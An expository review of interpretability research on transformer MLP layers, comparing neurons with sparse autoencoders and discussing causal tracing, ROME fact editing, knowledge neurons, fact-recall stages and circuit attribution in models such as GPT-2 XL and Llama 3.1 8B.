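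The **absorption** test measures whether one simple concept is spread over several units. For example, an SAE might have a latent for words that begin with S, but it might not activate on "snake" because a more specific snake latent already represents the first letter. SAEBench prompts the model for the first letters of words and measures how much of the information about the letter comes from latents other than the main ones. Neurons avoid this problem almost completely, but so does the random transformer, so a low score isn't evidence of learned features. The result reflects a side effect of training SAEs more than a strength of neurons.

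**Sparse probing** picks a few units whose average activation differs most between texts with and without a concept, such as positive sentiment. It then trains a simple classifier on those units and measures its accuracy on new texts. Neurons score 0.827, the SAE 0.846 and the random transformer 0.798, so neurons beat the random baseline by only 0.029 and the SAE beats it by 0.048. An untrained network still passes on information about which words are in a text, and the words alone are often enough to guess its topic or sentiment. Ye and colleagues describe neurons as comparable or slightly better on this test, but the SAE scored slightly higher both here and in the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B (0.879 against 0.876).

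In **automatic interpretation**, a test like the one Paulo and colleagues used, GPT-4o explains a unit and then judges which of 14 passages activate it. Most of the passages don't, so a judge that always answered "inactive" would usually be right, and the absolute scores mean little. The SAE scores 0.103 above the random transformer's 0.679, while the neurons score only 0.031 above it.

This is the SAE's clearest advantage in the table, but it nearly disappears when only the 10 most active neurons are kept, which gives a score of 0.772. In Llama, the score likewise rose from 0.751 for all neurons to 0.807 for the top 10, close to the SAE's 0.817. SAE latents may therefore be easier to describe largely because they are usually zero, and discarding small activations gives neurons the same property. The SAE's added benefit is that it reconstructs most of the output while staying sparse.

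The remaining tests measure whether changing units changes what the model represents. In one, Ye and colleagues took a classifier that had learned to rely on gender when predicting professions, removed the 20 units most closely tied to gender, and measured how much the classifier recovered. On a scale where 1 is full recovery, the SAE scored 0.170 and neurons scored 0.041. They put little weight on this result because scores ranged from below 0.1 to above 0.4 depending on how many units they removed.

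They trust a test called RAVEL more. It measures whether a method can change one fact about an entity, such as the continent Japan is in, without changing others, such as its capital. Both methods scored high on leaving the other facts alone (0.985 for the SAE and 0.952 for neurons), but they almost never changed the intended fact (success rates of 0.002 and 0.012). An edit that does nothing also leaves the other facts alone, so the high scores are weak evidence that either method works.

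Almost all the differences between neurons and SAEs are smaller than the variation across datasets and random seeds. Larger MLPs don't seem to have more readable neurons. Across Pythia models with 2,048 to 20,480 neurons per layer, the automatic interpretation score fell slightly, from 0.727 to 0.693.

A member of the team also rated 200 units from layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B without knowing which method each came from. The rater based each rating on the 10 texts that activated the unit most.

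| Source | Surface pattern | Broader concept | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| 10 most active neurons | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| SAE | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder | 16 | 11 | 23 |

Ye and colleagues' ratings of neurons and SAE latents were almost equal, whereas Bricken and colleagues' median rating was 0 out of 14 for neurons and 12 for latents. The difference may be partly because neurons look more interpretable when judged by their strongest examples, but that can't explain why 35 of the 50 SAE latents had no clear pattern. Bricken and colleagues also studied a much simpler model, with one layer and ungated neurons, and applied their SAE to the MLP's activations instead of its output. Ye and colleagues' setting is closer to current practice, but they had only one rater and 50 units per method, and they looked only at positive activations, although gated neurons also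 act through negative ones.

Ye and colleagues conclude that SAEs have only a limited advantage over neurons. That seems right for these tests, but the results only weakly support using neurons. Nearly three quarters of them were unreadable, and on two of the main tests the neurons barely beat a network that had learned nothing. SAEs trained on random transformers can look interpretable too, so tests of readability may be poor at detecting learned features. The methods may also have found different features despite their similar scores, since most of the transcoder's latents had no close match among the neurons.

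### Building features from groups of neurons

If one neuron takes part in several features, a natural next step is to look for groups of neurons that fire together. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, do this with *semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation*. They record the MLP activations for many tokens in a matrix A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and approximate it as

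A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a feature, a weighted combination of neurons. Each column of Y lists how strongly every feature is present at one token. The entries of Y can't be negative, so features can only be added together. The entries of Z can be negative because gated neurons can have negative activations.

Combinations of neurons can distinguish features that share a polysemantic neuron. Suppose the feature for Monday is (1, 1, 0) and the feature for Saturday is (1, 0, 1), where the numbers are weights on three neurons. The first neuron fires for both days, so it is ambiguous by itself. But if a token's activations are (2, 0, 2), they are exactly twice the Saturday feature and contain none of the Monday feature.

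The algorithm starts with random matrices Z and Y, then alternates between solving for the best Z with Y fixed and rescaling the entries of Y with Z fixed, keeping them nonnegative. After each round, it keeps only the largest 1% of the weights in every feature, or about 143 of the 14,336 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Multiplying a feature by W_down gives the direction it writes to the residual stream. Y also shows which tokens gave rise to each feature, whereas an SAE's latents have to be matched to texts afterwards.

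Shafran and colleagues ran the factorisation on only 200 sentences, which GPT-4o-mini had written to illustrate 20 concepts, and extracted between 100 and 400 features. They compared these with public SAEs trained on MLP outputs, and with 100-latent SAEs that they trained on activations from the same 200 sentences. To test detection, they had GPT-4o-mini describe each feature and write five sentences that fitted the description and five that didn't. More than three quarters of the features matched the fitting sentences better than the others. The factorisation generally did at least as well as the public SAEs and better than the small ones.

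The steering test is more informative because it changes the model's activity. Shafran and colleagues gave the model the prompt "I think that", amplified one feature, and let the model continue the text. They tried seven strengths in both directions for each feature, with eight continuations each. GPT-4o-mini then gave every continuation two scores from 0 to 2, one for how well it expressed the concept and one for fluency. They kept the best result for each feature.

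The factorisation beat both kinds of SAE at every layer tested in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. It also often matched or beat a supervised method that subtracts the average activity on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it. The combined scores were still modest. In Llama, they were 0.10 in layer 0, 0.27 in layer 8, 0.31 in layer 16, 0.45 in layer 23 and 0.31 in the last layer.

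The ranking may partly reflect the choice of concepts, because each method was scored on its own. Features from 200 sentences about 20 clear topics may be easier to express than latents drawn at random from a public SAE with tens of thousands of them. In later layers, each feature's description came from the words that its output direction promotes most, so the test partly checks whether amplifying the direction promotes those same words. This problem affects the SAEs too, and it makes a high score weak evidence about what a feature represents in ordinary text. It is also unknown whether the method works with thousands of features. Barez and colleagues note that systematic comparisons with SAEs at large scale are still limited.

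The experiment on days of the week is more convincing because it tests a specific prediction about particular neurons. The features for the seven days shared a core group of neurons, and each day also had neurons of its own. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the core group raised the logits (the model's raw scores) of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying one day's own neurons raised that day's logit by 0.5 to 4.5 in all seven cases, and lowered the other days' logits in 40 of 42 cases. So the model can build "Thursday" from neurons shared by all the days plus a few specific to Thursday.

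Shafran and colleagues take this as evidence that feature splitting in SAEs can reflect how the model combines neurons rather than SAE training. That reading is reasonable for days of the week, but other splits, such as the "red square" latent described earlier, could still come from the sparsity penalty.

### Whether the model relies on what is readable

The inputs that activate a neuron most strongly show what it responds to, and its value vector shows which words it would promote. Neither shows that the model's answers depend on that neuron. Hundreds of other neurons in the same layer may add to the output at the same time, other neurons may do the same job, and later layers may cancel the neuron's output or not use it.

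Amplifying neurons gives better evidence, but it only shows what they do at artificially high activations. Geva and colleagues made GPT-2's output less toxic by holding 10 neurons at a high activation, which doesn't mean that GPT-2 normally uses those neurons to avoid toxic text. Similarly, the neurons that promote "Thursday" when amplified may contribute little when the model computes which day comes after Wednesday.

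Neurons that are hard to interpret can still matter. In Gemma 2 2B, the 10 most active neurons are about as easy to describe as SAE latents, but they account for only 16% of the variance in the MLP output. The remaining 84% depends on thousands of weaker contributions that nobody has explained, and these may carry some of the information used to recall a fact. Finding out which neurons recall depends on requires switching neurons off or changing their weights and checking whether the model's answer changes.

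## Editing and disabling MLP layers to locate facts

Most experiments that edit or disable MLPs use short prompts that give a subject and a relation and have a one-word answer. For example, "The Space Needle is in the city of" should be completed with "Seattle".

### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced *causal tracing*, which runs the model on the same prompt three times:

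1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the researchers save its internal vectors.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the token vectors of the subject, so the model can no longer tell what the prompt is about.
3. In the restoration run, they add the noise again but replace one internal vector, at one token and one layer, with its saved value from the clean run. The model then computes everything after that point as usual.

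The researchers measure how much restoring a vector raises the answer's probability. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. If restoring a vector raised it to 0.401, the vector's *indirect effect* would be 0.4.

Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token recovered up to 8.7 points, at layer 15. Restoring only MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces the answer.

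These effects could occur even if the restored vector doesn't contain the fact. It might only identify the subject as the Space Needle, and later layers might then supply "Seattle". To test this, Meng and colleagues restored the stream again, but held the later MLPs at that token to their outputs from the corrupted run. Restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, while restoring higher layers worked almost as well as before. Holding attention fixed did not have this effect. The middle MLPs must therefore add something that the answer depends on, but they could just be recognizing that the subject's words belong together, as with "Eiffel" and "Tower".

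Causal tracing usually can't single out one MLP layer either. Hase and colleagues explain that, in practice, researchers restore several adjacent layers at once, often five or ten.

### Rewriting a fact with a rank-one edit

Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLPs take in a subject and output its properties, which attention later copies to the last token. To test this by editing weights instead of activations, they developed *Rank-One Model Editing* (ROME). It treats W_down as an associative memory, like the matrix of countries and capitals described earlier. The key is the whole vector of MLP activations that a subject produces, rather than one neuron's input weights, and the value is the MLP output.

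Suppose the aim is to move the Space Needle to Paris. ROME first finds the key k₀ by averaging the MLP activations at the subject's last token over about 50 texts with different random openings. It then uses gradient descent to find a value v₀, an MLP output that makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty keeps the model's continuation of "The Space Needle is a" close to the original, so that the subject is still a tower. Finally, ROME changes W_down so that k₀ produces v₀:

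W_new = W + (v₀ − Wk₀)(C⁻¹k₀)ᵀ / (k₀ · C⁻¹k₀)

W is the original W_down, and C records how strongly each neuron fires, and which neurons fire together, in a sample of Wikipedia text. The edit has rank one because the added matrix is the outer product of two vectors. In a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, 18,432 numbers would be enough to specify this matrix, although adding it could change all 58.7 million weights in W_down.

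The edit also affects other inputs. For an input with activations k, the output moves by a fraction s of the full change v₀ − Wk₀:

s = (k · C⁻¹k₀) / (k₀ · C⁻¹k₀)

For the Space Needle, s is 1. The matrix C keeps s small for most other subjects. Suppose an MLP has two neurons, one that fires for almost every subject and one that fires for very few, and C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the Space Needle's key is (1, 1) and another subject's key is (1, 0), then s is about 0.01 for the other subject. Without C, s would be 0.5, and the other subject would get half of the edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris.

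Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false statements. The table gives results for 7,500 of them in GPT-2 XL. The first two columns show how often the model assigned a higher probability to the new, false answer than to the true one. The last column shows how often it still assigned a higher probability to the true answer for similar subjects that the edit should not have affected.

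| Model | Original prompt | Reworded prompt | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Fine-tuning also inserted the new facts but damaged many more neighbouring ones than ROME did. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie collaborated with "a fellow physician" and had invented the first vaccine. The edit didn't change the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan.

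The edits generalised best when made at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18. This roughly matched the causal tracing results, and Meng and colleagues took the match as confirmation that middle-layer MLPs store facts. MEMIT, a later method from the same group, spreads each change over several MLPs and can insert 10,000 facts.

### Whether editing confirms the location

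The argument from editing assumes that if changing an MLP's weights changes the model's answer about a fact, that MLP stored the fact. To test this, Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, recalls correctly. They traced each fact and edited it at nine different layers. If the assumption were right, edits would work best in the layers where tracing finds the fact.

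Tracing effect and edit success were almost unrelated. At layer 6, where GPT-J is usually edited, their correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, which ROME and MEMIT normally edit, but editing those layers worked for these facts too.

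A ceiling effect accounts for part of this result, but not all of it. ROME achieved more than 96% of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these experiments, the layer explained an average of only 58.5% of the variation, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

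The likely explanation is that an edit can override a fact without replacing it. Suppose the MLPs in layers 16 to 20 add 5 to the score for "Seattle", and an edit at layer 6 adds 9 to the score for "Paris". The model now outputs "Paris", although the weights that produce "Seattle" haven't changed. The same edit would work wherever the model stored the original fact, so its success can't show where that fact is stored.

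Despite this objection, Hase and colleagues accept that causal tracing helped reveal the role of early and middle MLPs at the subject's last token, and that ROME works better on average at that token than at others. In their view, tracing shows where the model's activations carry information about a fact, which is a different question from where an edit works best.

Meng and colleagues had also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact, which would explain why edits succeed in several layers. But ROME worked even at layers 1 and 25 of GPT-J, well outside the middle. And if a fact can be written into any layer, a successful edit shows only that the layer could have stored it.

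### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, tried to locate facts more precisely, in individual neurons. They studied BERT, an older model that fills in blanks in a text, using the version with 12 layers and 3,072 neurons per MLP. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", they scored each neuron at the position of the blank. The score estimates how much the probability of "Dublin" rises as the neuron's activation a increases from zero to its actual value:

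score = a × (average slope of the probability between 0 and a)

In practice, they averaged the slope over 20 steps. They repeated this for several wordings of the fact and kept neurons that scored highly on most of them. This should remove neurons that respond to a particular phrasing.

The method found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. Dai and colleagues adjusted the threshold for each relation until the average fell between two and five, so this number doesn't show how compactly BERT stores facts. Two facts with the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two facts with different relations shared 0.09. Some "knowledge neurons" therefore seem to belong to a relation instead of an individual fact.

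Setting all of a fact's neurons to zero reduced the probability of the correct answer by an average of 29%, leaving about 71% of it. Doubling their activations raised the probability by 31%. The same changes to neurons chosen by activation alone had an effect of less than 2%. The fact's neurons clearly affect the answer, but the test is partly circular because the score used to choose them already estimates the effect of setting each one to zero.

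A test on text from web searches is less circular. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 when the text mentioned both the subject and the answer, with the answer blanked out, but only 0.019 when the text mentioned the subject and the blank replaced a random word. The neurons must therefore respond to more than the subject's name. However, they are near the top of the model and at the position where the answer will appear, so they may be responding to an answer that lower layers have already retrieved.

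Editing these neurons was much less effective than ROME. Dai and colleagues subtracted the old answer's word vector from the neurons' value vectors and added eight times the new answer's word vector. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited randomly chosen neurons. When Meng and colleagues tested a version of this method on GPT-2 XL, the model preferred the false answer in 28.7% of cases, up only slightly from 22.2% before editing.

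*Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) extends the search to models that also process images, and compares several ways of choosing neurons. Switching off the neurons chosen by one earlier method did the least damage to other knowledge, but it also suppressed the target fact less. As in the RAVEL test, an intervention can look precise because it has little effect overall.

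### The same edits on grammar

If these methods locate stored facts, they shouldn't work equally well on things that aren't facts. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied them to grammatical agreement, such as choosing "those horses" over "that horses". Dai and colleagues' method found one BERT neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those". Both were in the top layers, like BERT's factual neurons.

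Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely, but it had the same effect on "scattered", which is compatible with singular nouns ("scattered rioting") but occurs more often with plural ones. The neuron seems to reflect which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar. Switching off such neurons changed BERT's choice between the grammatical and ungrammatical word in at most 5.2% of cases.

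Niu and colleagues then tested whether ROME's edits carried over to related words and facts, not just to rewordings of the prompt. After they edited GPT-2 XL to say that a lawyer, not a dentist, treats a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". After they edited it to name Rome as Canada's capital, it still described Ottawa as the capital of Canada when the prompt began with "Ottawa". A grammatical edit that made the model use "is" with the plural subject "authors" didn't affect "pilots". They conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns", not knowledge.

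The failure to reverse a fact is weak evidence for this conclusion. Meng and colleagues had already noted that ROME edits work in only one direction. Models also often fail to infer "B is A" after ordinary training on "A is B", a problem known as the *reversal curse*. A one-way edit may therefore resemble the way models normally store facts. Whether a one-way association counts as knowledge depends more on how the word is defined than on what the MLP does.

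The toothache example is harder to dismiss, because the unedited model gave the right answer for both wordings. ROME seems to have inserted something narrower than the association it was meant to replace. The grammar experiments also show that the editing methods aren't specific to facts, but MLPs could still store facts in the same way they store grammatical patterns. Niu and colleagues want researchers to study attention and MLPs together, and reject Hase and colleagues' suggestion that understanding the mechanism better may not help with editing.

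More recent studies give further reasons to distinguish editing a fact from locating it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to matrices in Mamba, an architecture with no separate MLP blocks. This is possible because ROME's formula treats any matrix as a memory, whether or not it belongs to an MLP. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that ROME's rank-one change leaves a pattern in the weights that can reveal the edited layer and relation. An inserted fact can therefore be distinguished from one the model learned in training.

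Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, studied how editing one fact affects others. They trained a small transformer on 2,048 invented entities arranged in rings, with relations such as "two places clockwise". The model's internal vectors for the entities formed matching rings. Changing a single fact with ROME distorted these rings, and the distortion grew with the distance between an entity's old and new neighbours. They found similar damage in Llama and Mamba models when they edited facts about the order of the days of the week. The weights that ROME changes evidently support many related facts at once, so editing one fact can alter others.

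Some researchers now use ROME without trying to locate anything. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits models' moral judgements, uses an editing toolkit's default layer and skips causal tracing. Its main experiments are on GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model. Much of the evidence about where facts are stored also comes from GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

### Enriching the subject, then extracting the answer

Researchers can avoid the problem of overriding by following recall as it happens instead of inserting a new answer. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, did this with about 1,200 facts in each of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. For the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", they found three stages:

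1. Early MLPs add information about Beats Music to the residual stream at the subject's last token.
2. Attention brings information about the relation, ownership, to the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention in later layers uses the relation to extract "Apple" from the subject's vector.

Experiments that block attention suggest that information about the relation reaches the last token before information about the subject does. When Geva and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to the subject in a group of middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the rest of the prompt lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers.

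To see what the subject's vector contained, researchers converted it into scores for words. For "Iron Man", the top 50 words included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". The researchers then measured the share of the top 50 words that also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. At the subject's last token, this share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs at that token reduced the share by about 88%, whereas switching off attention in the same way reduced it by less than 30%.

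This is some of the best evidence that MLPs contribute factual information, because it concerns the model's own facts and compares MLPs directly with attention. But switching off ten MLPs is a drastic change, and it too may only have stopped the model from recognising the name. The conversion into words is also less reliable in early layers.

The third stage relies mostly on attention. In GPT-2 XL, the model's answer was the top word in at least one attention block's output at the last token for 68.2% of the prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. Attention did more than copy the most prominent word in the subject's vector, where the correct answer ranked about 1,000th on average just before attention extracted it.

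### Facts in attention heads

Some attention heads also seem to hold facts in their own weights. Geva and colleagues multiplied each head's value and output matrices by the model's word vectors, which shows what the head would write if it attended to a given word. When attention extracted an answer, they checked whether any head linked a word in the subject to that answer, meaning the answer was among the head's top ten outputs for that word. They found such a link for 30.2% of extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, the links were spread over 150 heads, some of which contained hundreds. Because the test uses the original word vectors, which no MLP has processed, the links can't come from facts that earlier MLPs added.

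*Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) examines the final stage more closely in Pythia-2.8b, using a small set of handwritten prompts. Given "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads attend to the subject and promote words associated with it, such as "Rome" and "Italy". Other heads attend to the relation and promote many countries, including "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" scores highest because both groups of heads promote it. The attention-only model of Nichani and colleagues looks up "Paris" in the same way, but the heads in Pythia read a subject vector that MLPs have already enriched.

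Subject heads can promote an answer that doesn't fit the question. One such head extracts "basketball" from Michael Jordan's name even when the answer should be a country. Other heads attend to both the subject and the relation and combine the two roles.

At the last token, the MLPs behave much like the relation heads. When the question is about a sport, for example, they promote many sports but don't promote the correct one above the others. Chughtai and colleagues studied MLPs only at the end of the prompt, while enrichment happens at the subject, so this doesn't conflict with the evidence for enrichment. An SAE on a late MLP's output at the last token might therefore have a latent for "names of sports" but none for the particular athlete's sport.

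The roles of attention and MLPs also differ between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) intervenes separately on attention and MLPs in several models. It confirms that early MLPs are important in GPT-style models but finds that factual associations in Qwen-based models are concentrated more in attention, so the result for GPT-2 may not apply to every transformer. But attention also moves facts between tokens, so the effect in Qwen doesn't prove that attention weights store them.

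### Reading the lookup neuron by neuron

Even where early MLPs supply facts, these experiments don't show how their neurons do it. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to work this out for one task, recalling whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football, using Pythia 2.8B and about 1,500 athletes. For athletes with two-token names, they reduced the lookup to five MLPs, in layers 2 to 6. Given the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname, these MLPs identified the right sport 86% of the time.

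The lookup needs a nonlinearity because neither name is enough. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both play basketball, but this doesn't mean that a Michael Duncan does. A neuron could recognise one athlete by computing

ReLU(Michael + Jordan − 1)

where each name counts as 1 if present and 0 if not. This gives 1 only when both names are present. With more athletes than neurons, each neuron would have to respond to several athletes, and each athlete would have to activate several neurons.

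The Google DeepMind team tested and rejected the explanation that each neuron recognises names directly and writes out the facts. Blocking the connections between the five MLPs hurt performance, so later MLPs must use what earlier ones compute rather than working in parallel. Under this explanation, the same neurons should also matter for every fact about an athlete, but when the team switched off neurons one at a time for nine facts about Michael Jordan, their effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated. The neurons that directly influenced the answer also mostly didn't combine the two names themselves. In the median case, their own nonlinearities accounted for only about 23% of the combined effect, and the rest came from earlier MLPs.

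A second hypothesis was that the first few MLPs scramble each full name into a distinctive code, and later MLPs look up the sport from that code. In its pure form, this predicts that the sport would be unreadable in the early layers and then suddenly become readable. Instead, simple classifiers trained on the residual stream improved fairly gradually from layer to layer, with a larger jump between layers 4 and 5. Even on the input, they were about 50% accurate, compared with 33% for guessing. A weaker version, in which scrambling and lookup overlap, is still possible but hard to test.

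The team did find one neuron with a clear role, in layer 5. It was usually more active for baseball players than for other athletes, and removing its variation raised the model's prediction loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. The neuron partly served to strengthen a signal from earlier MLPs that the player's sport was baseball. It also responded to unrelated text, such as "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External Links".

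Nanda and colleagues consider the attempt to explain the lookup mostly a failure. They suggest treating the early MLPs as a table that converts a whole name into a vector, without expecting its internal workings to be interpretable. They think it is more promising to study the facts in the resulting vectors, with tools such as SAEs, and how later layers use them.

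## Tracing circuits through MLP neurons and MLP outputs

Nanda and colleagues examined five MLPs for one kind of fact. Automatic methods can search a whole model for the neurons, MLP outputs or SAE latents behind a behaviour. Researchers can then compare these kinds of unit by how many of each it takes to account for the behaviour, instead of by how interpretable they look.

### Circuits and how to score them

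A *circuit* is a small part of a model that accounts for one behaviour. Its nodes are units such as neurons or SAE latents, and its edges are the effects of earlier units on later ones. A common test case is subject-verb agreement. After "The secretary near the cars", the model should give "has" a higher logit than "have", even though the nearest noun is plural. Researchers measure this with m, the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one.

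To test a circuit C, they set every unit outside it to its average activation over a set of prompts (*mean ablation*) and measure m again. They then do the reverse, ablating the circuit and leaving the other units alone. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, score the results as

Faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Completeness = (m(M without C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

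where M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every unit ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness score is better, despite the name. Suppose the full model prefers the right verb by 4 logits, and the fully ablated model has no preference. If the circuit alone gives 3.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. If the model without the circuit still gives 1.2, the completeness score is 0.3, because units outside the circuit can do part of the same job.

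### Ranking units by attribution

Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, and ablating each of them separately at every token would take far too long. *Attribution* methods estimate all the effects at once. Given two prompts that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, the simplest estimate for a unit is

score = (a − a′) × (slope of m with respect to a)

where a and a′ are the unit's activations on the two prompts. Researchers keep the units with the highest scores and then test them by ablation.

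This estimate assumes that m changes linearly between a′ and a, which is often wrong in a deep network. *Integrated gradients*, which Dai and colleagues used to find their knowledge neurons, averages the slope over several steps, which takes more computation. *Relevance patching* (RelP; Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) instead simplifies the model when calculating the slope, by treating the attention weights, the divisor in each normalisation and the scaling effect of SiLU as constants fixed at their values for the current prompt.

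Gated MLPs need one more rule because they multiply two quantities. If these are 2 and 3, the activation is 6. Multiplying each quantity by the activation's slope with respect to it gives 2 × 3 and 3 × 2, which add up to 12, so the gate would double the credit passing through it. RelP halves both shares so that they add up to 6.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared these estimates with the measured effects of swapping activations between prompts, on a task where the model must name the person who receives an object. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for the simplest estimate. But the test scored whole MLP outputs, not individual neurons.

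### Neurons against output coordinates

Early results favoured SAEs over neurons. In Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues explained most of the model's agreement behaviour with fewer than 100 SAE nodes, but needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. However, they used "neuron" for any coordinate of the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream, and these coordinates are largely arbitrary.

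Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, added the missing comparison with MLP activations. They used Llama 3.1 8B and four kinds of sentence:

| Position of the verb | Example | Right verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly after the subject | The parents | are | is |
| After a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |
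| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| After a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |

The candidate units were MLP neurons, the coordinates of the MLP output, attention output and residual stream, and SAE latents at those same three sites, taken from the Llama Scope SAEs with 8-fold expansion. For each kind of unit, they ranked the units on 300 pairs of prompts and tested the resulting circuits on 40 new pairs.

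With integrated gradients, circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits of MLP output coordinates, but still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, which is comparable to SAEs on the MLP output. Neurons also did well when they were ranked using single prompts instead of pairs of prompts.

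The results were similar in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For the 2B model, Arora and colleagues also tried SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and the extra width made little difference to circuit size.

Their explanation for the hundredfold difference is that MLP activations have a privileged basis and MLP outputs don't. Suppose a single neuron signals that the subject is plural. Its value vector will usually have nonzero entries in most of the 4,096 output coordinates, and each coordinate also contains contributions from thousands of other neurons. A circuit can therefore preserve the signal with one neuron but would need a large share of the output coordinates. The attribution scores fit this explanation, because they varied more and had more extreme values across neurons than across output coordinates.

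This is evidence against reading the MLP output one coordinate at a time, but not against training an SAE on the output. An SAE learns its own directions, and in this experiment its latents gave circuits about as small as those made of neurons. The neurons' value vectors are also directions in the output, so the output can be split into useful parts along either set of directions. The two sets may overlap, since *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that many transcoder latents closely copy single neurons.

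The comparison favored SAEs in one respect, because their circuits could include the SAE's reconstruction error as a node. Each such node holds 4,096 numbers that nobody has interpreted, whereas using neurons leaves no reconstruction error.

A small circuit can still be hard to understand. Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections among the top 1,000 neurons to reach 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that reasonably complete circuits still have too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

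### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to connect Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin. Researchers at Anthropic had already studied this question in a different model, using cross-layer transcoders.

RelP picked out 257 neurons. The researchers used automatically generated descriptions to select 23 with especially clear meanings and sort them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These match the groups in the Anthropic study. Because the researchers chose these 23 for their clarity, the match doesn't show what the other 234 do. The researchers had also excluded 12 neurons that were active on every dataset.

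The steering test is stronger evidence. Arora and colleagues multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4, which changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state.

They then scaled a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 by factors from 0 to 2 across 50 questions of this kind. In most cases, this switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

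The model clearly relies on this neuron, but the neuron probably doesn't store the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. It has the same effect for many states, so it seems to influence what kind of answer the model gives, while other parts of the model determine which city it names.

### Adding numbers with 28 neurons

Arithmetic gives a more detailed example of how neurons work together. Arora and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 10,000 addition problems and found neurons associated with each possible last digit of the answer. One neuron in layer 21 distinguished sums ending in 1 from all others almost perfectly. Its automatically generated description covers only the word "and" before lists, so a description based on general text can leave out what a neuron does in a particular task.

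In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) worked out much of the mechanism that the base version of Llama 3.1 8B uses to answer questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months as points on a circle and could in principle answer by moving six steps around it.

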